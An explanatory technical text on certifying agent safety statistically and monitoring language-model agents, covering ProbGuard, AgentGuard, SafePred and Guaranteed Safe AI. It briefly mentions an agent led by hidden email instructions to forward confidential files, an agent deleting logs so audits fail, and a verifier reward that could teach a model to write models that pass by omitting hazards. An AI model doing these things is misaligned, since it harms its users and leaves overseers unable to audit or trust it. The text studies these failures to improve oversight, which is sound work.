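Encounter models are necessary in aviation because nobody can wait for enough real collisions. Where failures are less serious, engineers can do without a model and instead run the agent in its real environment, counting how often it fails. This requires no assumptions about how the environment works, and the measured failure rate reflects any mismatch between training and deployment that is present during the trials. But it takes a very large number of trials.

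### Counting failures without a model

If an agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, the engineers need enough trials that an agent with a 0.1% risk would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

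They therefore need 2,995 trials without a failure. If one trial is a day in the cooled building, this takes more than eight years. Confirming the 2% requirement takes only 149 days. For a small risk p, the number of trials needed is about 3/p.

A single failure raises the number of trials required from 2,995 to about 4,740. Even an agent with a risk of 0.05%, half of what the requirement allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Its risk has to be about 0.01% for that chance to reach 74%. If the engineers retrain the agent, they have to start counting again.

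### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but its failure rate may be wrong. Engineers can measure that error on a small number of paired trials, in which they run the agent once in reality and once in the simulator from the same starting conditions. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, then

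corrected failure rate = simulated failure rate + average of (real outcome − simulated outcome) over the pairs.

Suppose a robot arm makes 200 paired attempts to put a cup on a shelf:

| | Simulated failure | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 12 | 4 |
| Real success | 2 | 182 |

The arm failed in 8% of the real attempts and 7% of the simulated ones, so the simulator's rate is one percentage point too low. In 10,000 further simulated attempts, the arm failed 6% of the time. Adding the one-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 7%.

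The uncertainty has two sources, the 200 differences and the 10,000 simulated attempts. The differences have a variance of 0.0299 and the simulated outcomes a variance of 0.0564, so the standard error is

√(0.0299/200 + 0.0564/10,000) ≈ 1.25 percentage points.

The normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 9.4%. The 200 real attempts alone give an interval of 4.2% to 11.8%, and it would take about 474 real attempts to match the narrower one. More simulation would barely narrow the interval further, because almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs.

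Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this method with a real robot arm and a physics simulator. They replaced the normal approximation with a method whose intervals are valid for any number of trials. They scored how well one policy, trained to put a tomato on a plate, handled about 120 other objects. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the width of the 90% confidence interval shrank from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than it would have taken to get an interval that narrow from real trials alone.

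The savings depend on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. In this test, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. For another policy it was 0.59, and the savings were about 20%. When Badithela and colleagues limited the second policy to three easy starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator did not help. To raise the correlation, they used the same random seed in both runs of a pair and averaged each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions.

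The guarantee assumes that the extra simulated objects come from the same population as the real ones, which was only roughly true in the experiment. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so Badithela and colleagues took the extra objects from a digital repository and removed those unlike anything in the real set.

For rare failures, the correction saves almost nothing. The real failure rate satisfies

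P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure where the simulator predicts success).

Only paired trials provide information about the last term. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%, the engineers need 2,995 pairs without such a case, which is as many real trials as they needed without a simulator. They can reduce this number only by assuming something about the simulator. If they assume, for example, that real failures happen only under conditions where the simulator predicts some risk, they can concentrate the real trials on those conditions.

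### Conformal calibration

The previous section used conformal prediction to bound tomorrow's temperature from recorded days, without a model. Engineers can also use it to add a safety margin to a model's predictions. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, describes the usual procedure, which for the cooling model would be:

1. Train the model and set aside n days that it never sees.
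2. For each of these days, record the model's worst miss, which is the most by which the real temperature exceeded the predicted one at any hour.
3. Sort the misses from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the tolerated chance of a larger miss.
4. Add this miss to every future prediction.

With 199 days and α = 2%, the position is 200 × 0.98 = 196, which corresponds to the fourth-largest miss. Suppose that miss is 0.8 degrees. If the model predicts a peak of 24.5 degrees for tomorrow, the widened prediction is 25.3 degrees, which is below a limit of 25.5.

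The ranking argument is the same as for the recorded temperatures, so tomorrow's miss has a 2% chance of being among the top four of 200. This argument requires the days to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. It holds even if the model is bad, but the margin will then be wide, perhaps too wide to be useful.

As before, the 2% is an average over the possible sets of recorded days. Calafiore gives a formula for how the risk varies from one set to another. In this example, the risk after calibration has a 44% chance of being above 2%. To be 95% confident that it is below 2%, the engineers have to use the largest of the 199 misses instead of the fourth-largest. The formula for the trial count also gives the smallest number of days needed to support such a statement, so a 0.1% risk again takes 2,995 days. But none of those days has to include a failure, and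 the engineers learn how many degrees of margin the model needs.

The guarantee also averages over different kinds of days. If 1% of days are very hot and the model is badly wrong on all of them, the 2% can still be correct.

The engineers again calibrate for 2% − ε to allow for a shift of up to ε between calibration and deployment. With 199 days and an ε of half a percentage point, they use the third-largest miss instead of the fourth-largest.

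Engineers sometimes want a separate margin for every hour. Calafiore shows that they can divide the total risk among the hours in any way, even if the errors at different hours are related. But splitting a 2% risk equally over 24 hours leaves 0.083% for each hour, which takes at least 1,199 calibration days. Using each day's largest error instead takes only 49 days.

Conformal calibration can also set the alarm threshold of a shield. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) does this for a robot that might spill a bottle. Before each short sequence of actions, a world model predicts the chance of a spill, and a backup controller takes over if the chance is too high. The threshold is based on the model's predictions just before recorded spills. With 19 recorded spills, for example, using the lowest prediction as the threshold would catch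 a new spill with 95% probability. This limits missed spills but not false alarms, and it requires enough real spills to calibrate on.

### Scenario guarantees

Conformal calibration sets one number, the margin. The scenario approach, from control engineering, gives similar guarantees when engineers use sampled runs to choose several numbers at once. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proves that the two methods are closely connected.

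Suppose engineers tune d parameters so that a safety condition holds in all but r of N sampled runs. For a broad class of problems, the chance that a new run violates the condition is at most (r + d)/(N + 1) on average. With 1,000 runs, ten parameters and five permitted exceptions, the bound is about 1.5%. Each parameter raises the bound as much as one exception does, since the engineers may have fitted it to a single run.

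In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use this approach to find situations that are dangerous for a trained agent. They collect 1,000 runs, compress the camera images into latent states and fit two boundaries around the safe states, one strict and one generous. Situations between the boundaries might be unsafe. They then train the agent further from starting states that lead to those situations and compute new bounds on its chance of violating the safety condition.

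They tested this on CartPole and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The bounds have a stated confidence of 99.9%:

| Task | Before further training | After targeted training | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
| CartPole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

The targeted training clearly worked better than training for longer. But an upper bound of 15% or 18% is far above a 2% requirement.

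The formula behind the bounds in the table is also wrong. It simplifies an established theorem but leaves out a term. For one parameter and no violations in 1,000 runs, the theorem gives a bound of 0.69%, while the simplified formula gives zero, which no finite number of runs can justify. The bounds therefore need to be recalculated.

The guarantee assumes that runs collected in training are representative of runs in deployment. This is the hardest part of the argument to establish for a system that will operate in a new season or a new building, although Prashant and Easwaran call the assumption "trivial".

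### How well video models predict robot failures

Every real trial takes up a robot and someone to reset the scene, so robot developers have a strong reason to use simulated trials instead. Since 2025, several groups have used video world models for this. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next camera images, and the policy reacts to them.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the largest comparison with real trials. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. People watched the eight-second generated videos and judged whether the robot succeeded. The model ranked the policies accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved.

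The team also used an image editor to add unfamiliar objects, toys or backgrounds to the scenes, and then built the same scenes in reality. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce performance the most and a distracting toy the least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates across the four kinds of change was 0.86.

Such a model can also reveal dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block beside it, and closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to close the laptop. The Gemini Robotics Team reproduced both behaviours with real props. These findings are useful even if the model's probabilities are wrong, because a real trial can confirm each one.

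Later papers report higher correlations. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88, and *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, but its model received each policy's actions in advance, so the policy never had to react to a wrong image.

As the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains, a high correlation means that policies with high real success rates also have high predicted ones. The predicted rates can still be wrong. If three policies succeed 90%, 92% and 94% of the time and the model predicts 50%, 52% and 54%, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every prediction is 40 points too low. For a safety requirement, the size of the error matters more than the correlation. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured this error over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, with a conventional simulator in place of reality. The average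 error was 12.9 percentage points for the baseline model and 7.1 for the improved one. The baseline tended to show the robot completing the task after a failed grasp.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, examined the failures themselves. They ran five policies on 20 tasks in a conventional simulator and in seven video models, and experts labelled how and when each attempt failed. They also ran the simulator a second time, to see how much the results vary by chance:

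| Measure | Best video model | Worst video model | Simulator run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.60 | −0.31 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of the stages at which policies fail | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.90 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 15.9 points | 33.5 points | 6.1 points |

These correlations are much lower than the earlier ones, probably in part because Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task. Pooling easy and hard tasks makes a high correlation easier to get, because a model only has to predict which tasks are hard.

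The models were especially poor at predicting when a small change causes failure. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy succeeded much more often in one scene than in the other. The video models underestimated the difference in 95% of the comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven models predicted any decrease, and both predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. This is worrying for safety work because engineers most need to know how close the agent is to conditions where a small change would make it fail.

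Models trained mostly on successful recordings tend to predict success. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured this by altering successful action sequences, for example by loosening the robot's grip, and running them to see which failed. In one set of simulated tasks, the model gave 80% of the failing sequences a high success score. After training on altered sequences and their true outcomes, four versions of the model gave high scores to 30% to 43% of them. On a physical robot arm, the share of failures that the model depicted as successes fell from 90% to 33%.

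The retrained model also raised more false alarms. In the version that scored 30% of failures as successes, the share of successes scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. At those rates, a policy that really fails 2% of the time would have a predicted failure rate of 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.38, or about 39%. In another set of tasks, the model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but 99% of successes as failures. Xu and colleagues rightly insist on reporting both kinds of error.

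Stopping a simulation when the model's predictions become uncertain may help. *SC3-Eval* (2026) uses an uncertainty threshold that ends about 5% of runs early. For a safety estimate, engineers should count those runs as failures, which alone could raise the estimated risk by almost five percentage points.

Badithela and colleagues suggest trying a video model in place of the simulator in the paired method. But the published correlations don't show how many real trials this would save, because they compare average success rates, and the savings depend on how well the model predicts individual trials. If a policy succeeds in 80% of both real and generated trials, but the generated outcomes don't help predict the matching real ones, the model saves no real trials even though the averages agree.

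### Watching for drift after release

All of these tests describe past behavior, but operators can keep comparing predictions with what happens after release. Violations are too rare to give an early warning, so operators can check each day whether the temperature stayed within the widened prediction range.

Operators who check the predictions every day need a sequential test, because an ordinary 5% significance test repeated daily would eventually give a false alarm even if nothing had changed. Suppose the widened prediction should fail on at most 2% of days, and the operators want to notice if this rises to 10%. They start with a score of 1. After each day on which the prediction fails, they multiply the score by 0.10/0.02 = 5. After any other day, they multiply it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. As long as the true failure rate is at most 2%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at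 most 5%. If the rate is 10% from the beginning, the score usually takes about six weeks to reach 20.

If the change comes after a quiet year, the score will have shrunk almost to zero and will take far too long to recover. A variant called CUSUM solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Because of the resets, false alarms will eventually happen. With an alarm level of 1,000, they come at least 1,000 days apart on average, and the test detects a rise to 10% in about three months.

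If the same change raised the daily risk of overheating to 5.4%, as in the hot summer of the previous section, the room would overheat about five times in the three months before the alarm. Operators can get a faster warning by tracking a more frequent event, such as a normal room becoming warm. In that summer, this happened in 10% of hours instead of 5%. A test on the hourly readings, with false alarms as rare as before, would detect the increase in a little over three weeks.

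Even a fast monitor can detect a change only after it has affected the data. If a valve sticks only above 25 degrees, the prediction errors will look normal until the first day that hot.

A monitor for an agent that relies on cameras may need to adapt when the images change. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, forecast the chance that a small racing car will stay on its track. They calibrate the forecasts so that when the forecast is 90%, the car stays on the track about 90% of the time. When the images start to look different from the training data, the system adjusts the network that assesses safety, without anyone labelling the new images. Mao and colleagues report far fewer false positives after such shifts. Operators still need to compare some of the new forecasts with real outcomes, because the system can't check them without labels.

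### When the certificate lapses

Operators should stop relying on a safety estimate when the monitor raises an alarm, when someone retrains the agent, or when conditions leave the range of the calibration data. They then need a plan that doesn't depend on the estimate. For the cooling system, they could switch to a conventional controller, or let the agent continue with a limit one or two degrees lower. They could also restrict the agent to conditions the data still cover, such as days below 30 degrees.

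A new estimate needs data from after the change. For the 2% requirement, conformal calibration takes at least 49 new days, or 149 for 95% confidence. Adding the old days would reach that number sooner but could make the estimate wrong, because the alarm is evidence that those days no longer represent current conditions.

Repeated certification also raises the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. If a company issues 20 certificates at 95% confidence, about one may be wrong. To keep the total chance of error over five certificates at 5%, each would need 99% confidence, which raises the minimum from 149 days to 228.

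Delgrange proposes recalibrating continuously instead of waiting for a certificate to fail. As the agent gathers experience, a verifier would keep recomputing how well the agent meets its requirement and how far the model can be trusted in each part of the environment. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier could reject a risky policy update, mark a route as uncertified, or have the agent collect more data where the model is weak. The agent would also plan fewer steps ahead wherever the model's error was large.

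This is a proposal, and Delgrange reports no experiments with it. Some of the parts exist, such as latent models with a measurable error, but nobody has shown that the whole loop works on a realistic system. Delgrange acknowledges that repeated verification may be too slow and that errors can build up as the model and the specification change. Collecting the data may also be dangerous. The delivery robot in the warehouse example can't safely learn how often forklifts use the shortcut by driving through it, so someone would have to provide that information another way, such as by installing a camera.

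## Language-model agents and proposals for general-purpose AI

An agent built on a language model can send emails, edit files and run commands, and it mostly observes text, whereas a warehouse robot has a position, a speed and a short list of possible moves. Nobody has equations for the language-model agent's environment, which has no obvious list of states. To check the agent with a probabilistic model, engineers first have to decide which facts about its situation matter for safety. Each tool use then becomes a move from one state to another.

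### From an agent's records to a warning

ProbGuard, the monitor that Wang and Wei developed with two colleagues, defines states by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, three questions are enough: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The answers give at most 2³ = 8 states, and an expert removes the impossible ones.

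When the program counts the transitions in the agent's records, it adds one to the count of every transition that the expert considers possible, so that unseen transitions don't get a probability of zero. If a state has three possible successors and occurs 184 times, a successor that never followed it gets a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%. After only two visits, the same successor would get 1/5, or 20%. Adding one is a sensible precaution, but with so few visits the probability comes mostly from the added counts rather than the records.

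For each state, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that the agent stays safe from that state onward. The monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ, so θ = 0.9 allows a risk of up to 10%. The monitor can stop the agent, or it can add a warning to the agent's prompt that names the rule, the current state and the risky transition, though the agent can ignore this warning.

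The standard query has no time limit, so it is useful only for tasks that end. For rules with a deadline, such as one requiring a car to move off within ten seconds of a green light, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, much as RECREG does for the submarine.

### How well the warnings work

Wang and Wei tested the monitor on household tasks in a simulator, with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. They used 30 recorded runs of each task to build its chain:

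| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The monitor's strictest setting cut unsafe runs by 94%, but it also prevented most of the useful work. Without a monitor, the shares of runs with a violation and runs with a completed task add up to 100%, so each run apparently ended in one or the other. At the strictest setting, 87% of runs ended in neither, presumably because the monitor had stopped them. Stopping 87% of runs at random would have left about 5.3% of all runs unsafe. The predictions therefore halved violations compared with random stopping, a much smaller reduction than 94%.

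Warning the agent worked better. It prevented about two-thirds of the violations and kept four-fifths of the completed tasks.

The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model, in seven simulated scenarios that led to a collision or a broken traffic law. The monitor gave a warning before every violation. At θ = 0.3, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds ahead, three of them less than a second ahead. Since each check takes about a tenth of a second, the shortest warning would have been useless in a real car.

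Stricter thresholds gave earlier warnings, up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but sharply increased false alarms. On safe test runs, the false-alarm rate was 0% at θ = 0.3, 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7. At θ = 0.3, the only setting without false alarms, the alarm doesn't trigger until the estimated risk exceeds 70%. A 2% risk limit would require θ = 0.98, far stricter than the θ = 0.7 at which every safe run triggered an alarm.

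The monitor runs quickly if the program computes the risks for all states in advance and looks them up. In the household test, each decision then took 5 to 8 milliseconds with the smallest models and less than 50 with 32 states, while computing a risk from scratch took 430. But each additional yes-or-no question can double the number of states, so 20 questions could produce over a million states.

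### What the guarantee assumes

ProbGuard comes with a PAC guarantee if it has enough recorded runs. The household models need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to estimate the true risk to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Wang and Wei used 30, and they say they were testing whether the monitor is useful, not certifying it.

The same guarantee is impractical for driving. The car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and some of its transitions have probabilities below 0.001%. As with the boiler that eventually either bursts or is retired, tiny errors in such probabilities can greatly change the final risk. Wang and Wei therefore use the observed frequencies for driving, which reduces the number of runs required to between 185 and 1,016. But this treats any transition missing from the records as impossible.

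Hoeffding's inequality gives the same figure of 185 runs for simply counting how many end in a violation. With 30 runs and a true violation rate of 40%, the rate estimated this way would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

The guarantee also assumes that the records come from the agent and conditions that the operators care about, and that the chosen states have the Markov property. The second assumption is hard to meet for a language-model agent, because its next action can depend on anything in its conversation so far. Suppose one agent has just read an email with hidden instructions to forward confidential files, and another has read an ordinary email. If the states record only that the inbox is open, both agents are in the same state, and the chain gives them the same risk, averaged over both cases. More records would make this average more precise but would not separate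 the two cases. Wang and Wei acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover a poor choice of states.

### Other monitors for agents that use tools

ProbGuard builds its chain before the agent goes into use. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes building the model while the agent runs. The developer defines the states and adds a line of code that logs every tool call. AgentGuard counts the transitions, and the model checker Storm recomputes the probabilities as the counts change.

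Koohestani demonstrates this on an agent that repairs software. The agent's states include understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. The model can estimate how many more steps the agent will need, and a very high estimate suggests the agent is stuck in a loop. Such a model can follow changes in the agent's behaviour, but it has the least data when the agent is new and operators know least about it. Koohestani reports no detection rates.

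One of AgentGuard's queries returns the maximum probability of a successful repair. This maximum assumes the best possible choice of tools, so the actual agent may be much less likely to succeed.

The monitor's detectors can also be unreliable. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that depend on fallible components, such as a detector for personal data. Suppose a file leaks only if two detectors both miss it, and they miss 2% and 3% of such files. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a leak is 0.06%. But both may fail on the same unusual files, and then the chance could be as high as 2%. The paper's method computes an upper bound that holds however the mistakes are related. On standard tests with agents that use a terminal or other tools, the method improved the balance between security and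 usefulness.

AgentSpec, a monitor by three of the researchers behind ProbGuard, compares each action with fixed rules and makes no predictions. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, taking milliseconds per rule. The survey found no study that applied model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that take hundreds of actions.

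### Language models as world models

A language model can also predict the consequences of an action without a list of states. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model in this way to guard agents that operate a computer. In one example, an agent changes the computer's system-wide version of Python to get a project running. The project works, but other programs that depend on the old version may break.

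Before each action, the language model describes the next screen and the action's likely effect on the rest of the task, then lists the safety rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent must propose another action and revise its plan. SafePred does not simulate several steps ahead, because Chen and colleagues consider such simulations unreliable in environments that change or contain attackers.

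SafePred achieved safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks. Its risk score reflects which rules the model expects the agent to break. Because this score isn't a probability, it can't be used to check whether an agent meets a 2% requirement.

Looking ahead with a language model before every action is also expensive, as *DreamGuard* (2026) points out in proposing a more efficient world model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, measured both the cost and the benefit. They compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction, and agents whose actions had to pass a prediction-based check. The table compares the first and last of these on digital office work and simulated household tasks:

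| Agent's model | Safety score in digital work, without → with check | Household tasks confirmed as completed safely, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The check raised the safety score of all four agents in digital work, but only one agent completed more household tasks safely. The check used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) in digital work and 3.2 times as many in the household. When predictions were optional, agents often didn't request them, and GPT-5.6-Terra never did in the household tasks.

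Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions themselves on recorded runs. Several models missed many more violations when predicting beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy often hid this, because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that labels every action safe is 95% accurate.

The most revealing test altered the predictions. For the Qwen agent in digital work, replacing the predictions' content with irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. Inverting the predictions raised the safety score to 90.1 and lowered task completion to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

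In another version, the program ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and used the actual result instead of a prediction. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the language model's predictions, so better predictions of the next step would probably not have made this agent much safer.

### Environment models written by a language model

Delgrange proposes that a language model write the environment model in PRISM's modelling language, because a model checker can process a program but not a prediction written in ordinary prose. If the delivery robot finds a corridor blocked, for example, the language model updates the requirement and the program, and a checker such as Storm either confirms that the requirement holds or reports a problem. The language model then revises the program, the robot tries the resulting plan, and its new observations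 start another round.

The checker can find an inconsistency in the program, but it can't detect that the program describes the wrong warehouse. This matters because the proposal also rewards the language model during training when its programs pass verification. That could teach it to write programs that pass easily, for example by leaving out the forklifts. Rewarding it for programs that correctly predict new observations would reduce this incentive.

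In *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications*, Saccon, De Martini and colleagues (2025) tested the part of this idea that turns a description into a model. A language model converts the description of a robot's task into logical rules. An ordinary program then expands the rules into an MDP, and Storm computes the best policy.

The tests covered 15 scenarios with block towers, a factory vehicle and a robot with two grippers. The models had between 14 and 2,027 states. GPT-4o made a few minor mistakes, such as using the wrong variable name, and GPT-5-mini made none.

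These results are encouraging, but experts had to supply the probabilities because the language model could not work them out. Someone also has to check the rules. The program that builds the MDP also assumes that a worker who can place a block on either of two pillars is equally likely to choose each one, although a real worker may nearly always use the closer one.

Language models did much worse on harder specifications. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to write specifications in TLA+, a language that Amazon and Microsoft have used to verify distributed systems, in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* With the best of four prompting methods, specifications from 25 open-weight models passed the model checker in 8.6% of attempts.

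That figure is out of date, since the models are from 2025 or earlier. Nothing passed under the other three methods, but the recorded errors included missing modules and conflicting directories, which may be partly faults of the test set-up. Bisharat and colleagues tried the five commercial models with only one of those three methods, so the results show little about those models.

A specification can pass the checker and still describe the wrong system. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, covers seven studies in which language models produce formal models for model checking. It mentions one case in which the researchers corrected the models by hand before checking them.

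### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to apply this kind of check to advanced AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

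The cooling check is a small example. The table of hourly probabilities is the world model, the 2% limit over 24 hours is the specification, and the backward calculation is the verifier. The definition also allows a set of world models, such as an interval MDP, or a probability distribution over models.

The world model need not describe the whole world, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes. For a requirement about room temperature, engineers need to model heat, equipment and perhaps the people who open windows. The task is much harder for an agent that manages a company's email, because they would need to model what recipients might do with the messages.

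The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop this approach, with Dalrymple as programme director and a budget of £59 million. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that checks another AI's proposed actions against a mathematical model before they take effect. The programme's aims were to develop tools for writing models and specifications, use AI to produce models and proofs, and try the approach in practical areas such as electricity grids. A grid is a reasonable place to start because engineers know the physics of power flow well and can state the limits on voltage and current as numbers.

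### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

If several world models fit the data, using only the most probable one can hide a serious danger. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio and co-authors, gives bounds on the probability of harm that hold even when the correct model is unknown. The oracle gives each model a starting probability and updates that probability by Bayes' rule as observations arrive.

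Let i\* be the true theory, P(i\*) its starting probability, and Pₜ(i\*) its probability after t observations. The argument relies on the fact that, for any chosen δ, the chance that Pₜ(i\*) ever falls below δ · P(i\*) is at most δ. With δ = 5%, the true theory has at most a 5% chance of ever losing more than 95% of its starting probability.

The reason is that observations come from the true theory. By Bayes' rule,

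1 / Pₜ(i\*) = Σ P(i) · Lₜ(i) / (P(i\*) · Lₜ(i\*)),

where the sum runs over all theories and Lₜ(i) is the probability that theory i gave to the observations so far. A false theory sometimes predicts the next observation better than the true one, but it can't do so on average. The expected value of 1/Pₜ(i\*) after the next observation is therefore no higher than its present value. A positive quantity with this property has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. The daily monitoring test relied on the same result. The observations need not be independent.

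Let hᵢ be the chance of harm from a proposed action according to theory i. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds at every time:

true chance of harm ≤ max Pₜ(i) · hᵢ / (δ · P(i\*)),

where the maximum is over all theories. The true theory is one of them. Since Pₜ(i\*) is at least δ · P(i\*), its own term is at least as large as the true chance of harm, and the maximum can't be smaller.

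This bound is very cautious. Suppose the true theory started with a probability of 10% and δ is 5%, so that δ · P(i\*) = 0.5%. If the leading theory now has a probability close to 1 and predicts a 0.1% chance of harm, the bound is still about 20%. The bound would fall below 2% only if the leading theory predicted a chance of harm below 0.01%.

A second method often gives a tighter bound. The oracle discards every theory whose probability is below a cut-off, and uses the highest chance of harm predicted by the remaining theories as the bound. If the cut-off is just under 0.5% in this example, the true theory stays in the set with at least 95% probability. A rival theory with a probability of 1% that predicts a 50% chance of harm keeps the bound at 50%. Once the evidence lowers that theory's probability to 0.4%, the oracle discards it, and the bound falls to 0.1%.

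Nobody knows which theory is true, so setting the cut-off requires assuming a minimum for P(i\*). If 1,000 theories start with equal probability, the cut-off falls to 0.005%, and a rival theory that predicts harm stays in the set for much longer. Covering more possibilities makes the bound more reliable but less useful. The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time, so small permitted risks can add up over many decisions.

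The bigger assumption is that the true theory is on the list, because Bayesian updating can adjust the weights of listed theories but can't add one that the designers left out. The two buildings behave identically up to 30 degrees, but one has a chiller that cuts out above that, so mild days never change the relative probabilities of the two theories. If those probabilities start out equal, an oracle with both theories on its list will keep giving 100% as its bound for a hot day. An oracle with only the reliable-chiller theory will give 1.5%, even if the real chiller cuts out.

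### Objections to modelling open environments

People and institutions are much harder to model than heat. They learn, make agreements and respond to the AI system, so their past behaviour may not predict their future behaviour well. A model that allows a person to do anything avoids this problem, but its upper bound on the probability of any harm that a person could cause is 100%. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI can reply that the method doesn't need to cover all of society. An AI that proposes settings for a power grid can be useful even if a verifier permits only settings that keep the equipment safe under every plausible level of demand.

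This reply works for the grid, but it gives up much of what makes a general-purpose agent attractive. It also depends on the restrictions holding in practice. If a model is built on the assumption that agents can't communicate with each other, for example, its guarantee no longer applies once they do.

Harm is also hard to specify. Engineers can turn "don't leave the stove on" into a precise rule, but there is no agreed way to do this for "don't harm the company". Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes later audits impossible by cleaning up log files. A specification that listed only data leaks and crashes would allow this.

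Designers can require an agent to satisfy several specifications at once. They can also prohibit whole classes of action, such as permanent deletion without a person's approval. Broad prohibitions prevent harms that nobody thought to list, but they also block useful work. In ProbGuard's household test, the strictest setting stopped the agent from completing nearly five-sixths of the tasks it would otherwise have finished.

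The errors grow with the length of the task. For an agent that takes 300 actions, limiting the error in the estimated risk to one percentage point using the nα bound and Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1.7 billion visits to a state, even if that state has only two possible successors.

Engineers can shorten the horizon instead. If a person reviews the agent's work every 20 actions and can undo it, each check has to cover only 20 steps, and the number of visits falls to about 7 million. That is still a lot of data, and the review helps only with harm that the reviewer can see and undo at that point. The deleted logs, for example, might look harmless until an auditor asks for them.

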